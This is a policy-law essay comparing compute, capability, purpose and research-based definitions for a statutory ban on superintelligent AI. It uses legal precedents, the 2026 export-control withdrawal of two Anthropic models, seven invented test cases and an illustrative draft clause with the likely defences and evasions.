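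The EU and California took opposite approaches to revising laws that impose duties rather than bans. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that the AI Act lets the Commission change its thresholds by "delegated act" and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object and can extend that by another three. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

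In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which preceded SB 53, LawAI called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law without it may soon fail to cover the systems it was written for. It acknowledged fears that agencies would extend their powers too far and would lack the expertise to update definitions well. It recommended regular reviews with fixed procedures and timelines. Fixed dates would be even more useful in a criminal law, since researchers would know when to check the law for changes.

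### The Novichok amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its lists of chemicals than for changing the rest of the treaty. A member proposes a change, the treaty organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days, and the change passes if no member objects in the next 90 days. If one does, all the members decide together.

The parties first changed the lists after the Novichok attack in Salisbury. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed a longer list. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, leaving out one disputed group of chemicals from the Russian list. The changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

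The delay did little harm because the ban never depended on the lists. The amendment mainly brought the chemicals under declaration and inspection. By contrast, if an AI ban relies on a compute threshold, any training run below it is legal until somebody lowers the threshold. An AI law could follow the treaty by using numerical thresholds, which quickly go out of date, to decide who must report, and a general definition to decide who is guilty. That definition would have to be clear enough for a criminal court, and it is much harder to define building a superintelligence that clearly than poisoning people.

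### What Congress can delegate

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so courts sometimes ask whether Congress has handed too much of it to an agency. To pass this test, a statute needs only to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one. LawAI warned in 2024 that the justices might adopt a stricter test.

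In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's delegation of power to the Federal Communications Commission over the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidise services for poor and rural customers. Congress had set no maximum for the fees. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, held that it had still told the commission clearly enough what to fund and what limits to observe. She repeated that Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical question. Setting a compute threshold is a technical question, but it could determine what the largest American companies may build. A careful Congress would therefore list the factors that the agency must consider, and perhaps the highest and lowest thresholds it may choose.

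Agencies can also define crimes, within limits. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Court allowed the prosecution of shepherds who had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit that the Agriculture Department's rules required. Congress had made breaking those rules an offence and set the penalty. Later decisions require Congress to do both.

The Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress must give officials stricter guidance when breaking their rules can lead to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld the convictions of two people who made a stimulant that the Attorney General had banned by temporary order. The Court left the question open because the statute would have passed a stricter test too. The Attorney General had to find an imminent danger to public safety, consider three listed factors and give 30 days' notice, and the ban expired after a year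 unless officials extended it by six months. The statute is a good model for a power to add dangerous AI skills to a list. A power with similar limits would also be more likely to survive a court challenge than an open-ended one, since several justices want tighter limits. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues objected to a law that let the Attorney General decide which past sex offenders had to register or face prison.

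Agencies also now have less room to interpret a statute that doesn't clearly authorize them to define its terms. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. LawAI illustrates the difference with a 2010 rule in which the Energy Department treated motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court upheld the rule because the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would choose the reading it found more faithful to the statute.

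LawAI concludes that Congress can largely avoid this problem by explicitly authorising the agency to define the term. The authorisation also has to be broad, because an agency that can only adjust a compute figure might be unable to respond if another factor, such as computation at run time, became more important.

Even before 2024, courts did not give such deference to prosecutors' readings of criminal laws. For example, the federal firearms agency had told makers and owners more than ten times that bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to let it fire almost as fast as a machine gun, were legal. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the agency reclassified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the agency had gone beyond the definition Congress wrote. Under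 the Sanders–Casar bill, a department that stretched the words "most domains or tasks" to cover a newly dangerous model would risk having a court reject its reading in the same way.

### Answers before the act

An imprecise definition does less damage if people can get a ruling on their own case before they act. An American exporter can send a product's specifications to the Bureau of Industry and Security and ask which entry on the control list covers it. Under its rules, the bureau is supposed to answer within 14 days, or within 30 for a more general question.

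American agencies give similar answers about whether planned conduct would be a crime. Paying a doctor to refer Medicare patients can bring up to ten years in prison, but a hospital unsure about a proposed arrangement can ask the health department's inspector general for an opinion. The opinion binds the department, which publishes it without the hospital's name, so it also serves as an example for others. The Justice Department will say within 30 days whether a planned payment abroad would break the law against bribing foreign officials. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the payment is legal, which prosecutors can rebut.

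Companies seldom use the bribery procedure, probably because they don't want to draw prosecutors' attention to a doubtful deal. It has produced only one or two published opinions in a typical year. An AI company would have the same worry about a doubtful training method, and would also have to reveal the method. It would be more likely to request an opinion if the regulator had to keep the details secret, and if following the opinion were a complete defence until the regulator withdrew it.

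English prosecutors cannot promise in advance not to prosecute. Diane Pretty, who was paralysed by motor neurone disease, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions to undertake not to charge her husband if he helped her to die. The House of Lords held in 2001 that the Director had no power to excuse a crime before anyone committed it. In 2009, in a case brought by Debbie Purdy, the Lords ordered the Director to publish the factors that would weigh for and against prosecution. A British ban could therefore come with published guidance under existing law, but binding rulings would need their own clause, which ControlAI's bill lacks. The bill requires the Home Secretary to publish guidance on when chip suppliers should become suspicious of a customer, but it requires no comparable guidance for developers, who face much heavier sentences.

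Published examples would help developers most in ordinary cases, such as a coding assistant or a university's hyperparameter search. They also show regulators where a definition fails, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's answers about intrusion software did in 2015.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own errors. It removes the names and warns the industry about recurring hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but gives no protection for accidents or crimes. A similar self-reporting scheme for AI could help regulators learn how often ordinary training unintentionally improves a listed skill, which they would need to know to set a sensible threshold.

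The scheme in clause 23 of the UK bill would also reduce liability for anyone who helps expose another person's offence before coming under investigation, as competition regulators do for the first cartel member to confess. Clause 24 would give whistleblowers immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach, but only from prosecution "under this Part". The clause is in Part 4, on enforcement, while the offences of developing a superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported an illegal project after working on it could still face a life sentence. This is probably another drafting error, and changing "Part" to "Act" would fix it.

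### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the American government forced their withdrawal without relying on any legal definition of dangerous AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which requires a single exporter to get a licence for something the general rules may not cover. The department had used such a letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

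An online service cannot easily check its customers' nationality, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but Reuters obtained the letter. The letter's stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic complied but disputed the rationale.

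The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let trusted partners, including major American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default".

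The letter relied on two existing powers, according to a Cyber Security News report, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*: a 2018 law on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rulemaking procedures and from ordinary court review, so Anthropic would have had few ways to challenge the letter.

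Lawyers doubted that the powers reached this far. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but people who use a chatbot receive its answers, not the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein theorized that individual answers might count as technology if they contained the information needed to make something already controlled. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objected that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or items. The department had also said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

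Other critics objected to the method more than the legal theory. Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that created a "voluntary" framework for testing frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had become an involuntary system of preapproval in practice. Transformer described an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* and suspected that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. There is no direct proof of that motive, and the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later count somewhat against it. But nobody could rule it out, because the government had published neither a test for dangerous models nor its evidence that these two models met it.

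The administration defended the letter as a lawful response to a security risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). His claim about the law is debatable, since the 2018 law sets up an interagency process to identify the technologies it covers. The need for speed is a stronger defence, because officials who thought a public model could help hostile intelligence services had no time to write a rule, and they lifted the restriction within three weeks.

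Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

The letter was precise about what it covered, since it named two products. But it gave no notice, because no developer could have worked out from published law that a new model would need a licence. Anthropic could comply by switching the models off, so the lack of notice cost it 18 days of sales. If the same power had carried a prison sentence for having trained the models, it would have failed in court for lack of notice.

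Clause 29 of the UK bill would create a comparable emergency power with more safeguards. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity if a precursor skill in one of its systems had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would have to consider milder measures first, and the order would have to state its grounds and evidence and last no more than six months. A developer would commit an offence only by disobeying the order, and the maximum sentence would be two years. Parliament would receive the reasons only if the Home Secretary renewed the order, so an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's could happen without a public explanation.

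## The definitions compared on the same cases

Each definition looks best on the cases its supporters have in mind, so this section applies them all to the same seven cases. The cases are invented but use ordinary figures.

1. **Frontier model.** A company trains a general model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three months' work for 100,000 H100 chips. It wants to sell an office assistant. The model can break into some networks, and agents based on it write most of the company's code.
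2. **Distilled model.** The same company trains a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of the frontier model's answers. It runs on a laptop and keeps much of the larger model's hacking skill.
3. **Enzyme designer.** A biotechnology firm trains a model on protein sequences with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It cannot hold a conversation.
4. **Security product.** A start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and fine-tunes it to test clients' networks.
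5. **Research agents.** An AI company sets 2,000 copies of its best model to look for better ways of training the next one. A manager approves the plan on Monday and reads the results on Friday.
6. **University paper.** Three academics publish a method that cuts training computation by a third. They tested it on small models and let a coding agent run the experiments overnight.
7. **Secret project.** A national laboratory trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a classified cluster, to plan cyberattacks on foreign air defences.

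The capability test is the Sanders–Casar ban on any system with one precursor characteristic, and the compute test is the same bill's pause at 10²⁵ operations. The purpose test, from clause 7 of the UK superintelligence bill, is whether the work is "designed to develop" a superintelligence. It leaves out the clause's additions for listed skills and research aims. Research has two columns because the MIRI draft treaty restricts methods by their expected effect, while clause 6 of the UK bill restricts automated research.

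| Case | Capability | Compute | Purpose | Research (treaty) | Research (UK bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| Distilled model | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Enzyme designer | Unclear | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Security product | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Research agents | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Caught |
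| University paper | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Secret project | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Missed |

### Verdicts that need explaining

The treaty's research rule does not cover the frontier model, because a company that uses a known training method on more chips has not invented anything. Scher and colleagues rely on their compute limit to stop that model. Under the UK bill, whether the model is prohibited depends on how much of the engineering the company's AI agents did between human approvals.

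Training the distilled model takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer also counts the computation that produced the answers, as the European Commission would require, and the frontier model uses 200 billion weights for each token, the total rises ninefold to about 4.5 × 10²³. That is still less than a twentieth of the threshold. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of its V3 model, the whole job would cost roughly $600,000, also far below the $5 million at which the distillation rule passed by New York's legislature would have applied.

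The bill makes the opposite mistake with the enzyme designer. The threshold that Stan reports from the bill's longer summary counts operations without testing for generality, so it covers this narrow model. Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true of small ones, but a drafter would have to add the word "general-purpose" to exempt this model. Whether the capability definition covers the enzyme designer is unclear, as with AlphaFold, because "uplift" is undefined.

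Fine-tuning 400 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes the start-up about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around one eighty-thousandth of what the original developer used. But if an "advanced AI system" is any system trained on 10²⁵ operations, whoever performed them, the fine-tuned model is one too, and changing it may count as developing it. A court could read the pause either way. Counting the original training would stop every small company from adapting a large open model, while counting only the new training would let anyone improve such a model without limit.

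The bill's capability test covers what the research agents' model can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Its list includes the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, so the company would break the law even if it rented the model only to accountants. The magazine Reason reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that "greatly" does not modify "automate".

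The academics cut computation by a third, which is equivalent to about four months of ordinary progress, so an official would have to decide whether that saving was "dramatic". Their coding agent also chose several settings while they slept, and whether a person approved those settings in time depends on the undefined word "stage" in clause 6.

For the secret project, whom the law binds matters more than how it defines the prohibited system. ControlAI's bill binds the Crown, but the American prohibition, as Reason paraphrases it, bars any "person" from developing such a system. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a statute does not include the government. Sanders and Casar wrote "person or entity" in their summary, which may be enough to cover the government. Companies or universities run 16 of the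 Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under contract, so most of the staff would be covered anyway.

The laboratory's purpose is also harder to establish now. In September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had said that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. If federal paperwork uses "super intelligence" even for a payroll program, finding the term in a project's budget would not help a prosecutor prove the project's purpose. A British prosecutor would have a different difficulty, because clause 3 might cover the system, as it might cover a drone swarm, even though nobody at the laboratory thinks of the system as a superintelligence.

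### Where each approach is weak

| Approach | Notice before the act | Ease of proof | Resistance to evasion | Ageing | Harm to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Poor before testing | Fair for a named skill, very poor for superintelligence | Good against new techniques, poor against faked test results | Slow | High for coding and security tools |
| Compute | Good | Good far above the limit, poor near it | Poor against distillation | Fast | Moderate, mostly to large scientific models |
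| Purpose | Good | Fair with internal emails, poor without | Poor, since a sincere developer has nothing to hide | Slow | Low |
| Type of research | Fair for a named objective, poor for an expected result | Poor, since research leaves few traces | Fair | Moderate | High for universities and safety teams |

Compute and capability definitions complement each other best. A developer knows the size of a training run months before it knows what the model can do, so a compute rule can give the advance notice that a capability rule lacks. A capability rule can cover distilled models, which would fall below any sensible compute limit. A purpose rule supplements a compute rule by covering developers who split their runs to stay under the limit.

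Research rules instead address the steady fall in the computation needed for a given ability. Lowering the compute threshold every year gives part of the same protection without regulating what academics write.

None of the approaches finds a secret project. That takes inspectors, chip records and people willing to talk, whichever definition the law uses.

### Proposals that already mix approaches

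Drafters have only recently started combining definitions. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a 2024 forum post, reports that five to ten people, some of whom knew about policy, were asked the question in its title. All of them said they had not thought about it.

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 all combine at least two approaches. Scher and colleagues combine compute limits with research limits. ControlAI uses an outcome, a list of skills and a research objective. Sanders and Casar use a comparison with humans, an outcome, a list of characteristics and a compute threshold. In most of these texts, a project is prohibited if it meets any one of the tests, so each added test closes a gap but also widens the ban. A law that prohibited any project covered by at least one of the five columns in the first table would catch six of the seven cases and leave the university paper in doubt.

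A definition that required a system both to exceed 10²⁵ operations and to show a precursor characteristic would be too narrow. It would clearly cover only the frontier model and the secret project, and the research agents and the distilled model would be legal.

The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 avoids this choice by using each test for a different purpose. According to U.S. Congress records, developers must submit to testing based on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the definition of superintelligence guides what the testers look for. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different trigger, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. This requires votes in both houses and normally the president's signature, so it is nearly as slow as passing a new law. The testing programme also ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The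 bill is well designed as a research programme for legislators, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from building a system, though a developer who refuses testing may not release one.

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill than his own. Reason reports that he told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to his existing bill, which according to Reason mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A skinny bill would be an activity-based ban. Of the seven cases, it would cover the research agents but not the enzyme designer or the security product, which is an improvement. The frontier model would be harder to classify because the company's agents write most of its code. To settle that case, the skinny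 bill would need the definition of automation that the longer one lacks.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause gives each approach a separate role, as Hawley and Blumenthal did, but adds a criminal offense. It illustrates how the parts fit together and where they don't, and is not a recommendation.

The draft law restricts AI development by training compute and by capability. Under the compute rule, nobody may start to train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting all models trained in order to be combined, until the Regulator has approved a plan for testing it. Under the capability rule, a person commits an offence by recklessly developing or running an AI system that can, with no human directing the material steps, reach the levels in the Schedule for breaking into computer networks or creating AI systems more capable than itself. A person is reckless who knows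 of a substantial risk of that result and unreasonably takes it. Starting a training run of 2×10²⁵ operations without an approved plan breaks the compute rule even if the system would reach neither capability level, but it breaks the capability rule only if the system can reach one and the developer was reckless. A system trained with 10²⁴ operations in total is outside the compute rule, but recklessly developing it is an offence under the capability rule if it can reach either level. The capability rule exempts registered research that modifies a published model, using fewer than 10²² operations in total and no internet connection. The Regulator must review the compute limit and the Schedule by 1 March each year, and changes take effect 90 days after publication. Both rules bind the government.

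**"Start to train".** The duty begins when a developer books the chips, so it can check beforehand whether the rule applies.

**"10²⁵ operations"** is also the Sanders–Casar figure, but under this definition a company above it has to submit a plan instead of stopping. The paperwork delays the enzyme firm by some weeks, which seems tolerable.

**"In order to be combined".** This is a purpose test, confined to the one place where emails are likely to prove the purpose.

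The phrase **"a plan for testing it"** means that the regulator approves how and when the developer will test the unfinished model, but does not certify that the model will be safe. Staged tests give the developer the knowledge that subsection (2) depends on.

*Reason* reports that the Sanders–Casar bill, as introduced, punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* calls strict liability essential. It argues that product safety law and export controls already penalize risky conditions regardless of intent. It also argues that a ban defined by catastrophe comes too late, and that nuclear treaties succeeded by forbidding concrete precursors.

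The point about precursors is right, and the Schedule follows it. The argument for strict liability is weaker where prison is involved. American export law imposes civil fines without proof of fault but requires a wilful violation for a prison sentence. The same approach would suit this clause, with fines for anyone who breaks subsection (1) and a criminal trial only for those who knew the risk.

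The word "running" in "developing or running" covers the 2,000 agents, which nobody trained for the purpose, and a model that becomes dangerous only when it computes for much longer.

**"With no human directing the material steps".** ControlAI's clause 5 is the model for this phrase. "Directing" sets a higher standard than approving.

**"The levels in the Schedule".** Under the Schedule, for example, a system would reach the hacking level if it broke into 20 of the regulator's 40 test networks, with ten attempts and at most $5,000 of computing on each. Whoever sets these numbers decides whether the ban covers models already on sale or only their successors.

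The clause names two capabilities, while the UK bill names four skills and the American bill names six characteristics. Leaving out fundraising protects the hedge fund, leaving out deception protects safety researchers, and leaving out weapons "uplift" protects the enzyme firm. But with these omissions, the clause would also permit a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and some other law would have to deal with it.

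**"Registered research".** A team can build a small deceptive or hacking model to test its defences if it registers the work, starts from a public model and keeps the machines offline. The limit of 10²² added operations applies "in total", so the team cannot add that many every month.

With the wording "by 1 March each year", researchers know when to look for changes, and 90 days lets them finish or redesign a project. If the regulator misses the date, the old figures stay in force.

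Unless a law says that it binds the government, an American court might hold that it does not cover a federal laboratory. Secret work can be approved in secret. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for example, a judge must approve the warrants that ministers issue for intercepting communications, and the public does not see them.

| Case | Approval before training | Offence |
|---|---|---|
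| Frontier model | Yes | If it reaches a Schedule level and the company knew of the risk |
| Distilled model | No | Same test, and the larger model's scores make the risk hard to deny |
| Enzyme designer | Yes | No |
| Security product | No | If it reaches the hacking level, since a product is not research |
| Research agents | No | If the agents reach level (b) |
| University paper | No | No |
| Secret project | Yes | Same test as for the frontier model |

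The start-up is still the difficult case, because its clients consent to the break-ins and their networks may be safer as a result. A regulator could license such products, but a licence protects only the seller's honest customers, and somebody would eventually steal or leak the weights. Any definition will either prohibit some defensive tools or allow AI systems that are good at breaking into networks.

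### What a defence lawyer would say

A company charged over the frontier model would first argue that it was reasonable to continue the run because the regulator had read the test plan and let it start. American courts take this kind of argument seriously. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions because a state commission told them they could. To limit this defense, the clause would need to say that approval covers only the start of the run. Even then, a company that carried out every test on time and acted on the results would probably, and rightly, be acquitted.

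Paragraph (b), "more capable than itself", is the weakest part of the clause and would be the next target. A simple hyperparameter search program can do nothing but search, so it routinely produces models more capable than itself. The Schedule could restrict the comparison to general ability and name the tests, but companies would train for those tests, and the number of tests a successor must do better on would be as arbitrary as "most domains or tasks". Also, the only way for a regulator to find out that an agent had reached this level would be to let it build the better system, which the law exists to prevent.

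Paragraph (a) is easier to defend against the lawyer's likely objection, citing *Johnson*, that "substantial risk" is a guess. The risk is that a particular system will reach a published score, so the jury can look at the scores of earlier checkpoints and at what the engineers wrote about them. If a model broke into 18 of the 40 networks in March and the company kept training without another test, the jury has considerable evidence of substantial risk. If the last score was 4, the company has a real defence.

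The prosecution would also have to disclose the test networks, so the regulator would need new ones for the next case. Replacing them is expensive, but examination boards similarly write new exams every year.

### What a developer would try

A developer who wanted the prohibited system could legally start by training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run of that size will match the ability of today's run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ within twelve months. The regulator would have to cut the threshold by about two-thirds every March to keep models of the same ability under review. American officials raised their limits on computer exports every time they changed them, and an annual review gives companies a yearly chance to lobby for increases.

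Below the threshold there is no test plan, so the developer could also decline to test. Subsection (3) requires knowledge of the risk, which a company that never tested for it may not have. ControlAI closes this gap by treating a failure to consider the risk as recklessness, but that could mean a life sentence for carelessness. A milder fix would make it a finable offence to train any general model above 10²³ operations without running the regulator's hacking test. The full test costs up to $5,000 for each of 40 networks, which could be more than the cost of the smallest of these training runs, so the regulator would have to offer a cheaper version for them.

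Splitting the system between companies would be a cleverer way around the law. One company could sell a model that plans attacks, another could sell a tool that writes the attack code, and a customer could connect them. Neither product would reach the Schedule level alone. The customer would be "running" a system that does, but a prosecutor would have to show that the customer knew what the combination could do. Emails between the two companies might expose a scheme, but if the companies had never had any contact, neither would have committed an offence.

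Sham supervision is an easier problem. If a developer paid someone to click "approve" on each of the agents' steps, the logs would show a person approving 4,000 decisions in an afternoon, and a jury would be unlikely to count that as "directing."

The simplest way to evade a national ban is to leave the country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries agreed to pause without enforcement elsewhere, they expect the next developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. No drafting of a domestic clause can fix this, though one country's ban could still cover any company that needs that country's chips, staff or customers.

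Subsection (1) holds up best against these attacks. A prosecutor can prove a run of 10²⁶ operations from invoices and logs, and hiding one is evidence that the company knew it was breaking the rule. Paragraph (a) works for large developers that test their models, but for smaller ones it would need an added duty to test. Paragraph (b) would have to be dropped. The nearest workable substitute is a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying, which would delay the 2,000 agents but not stop them.
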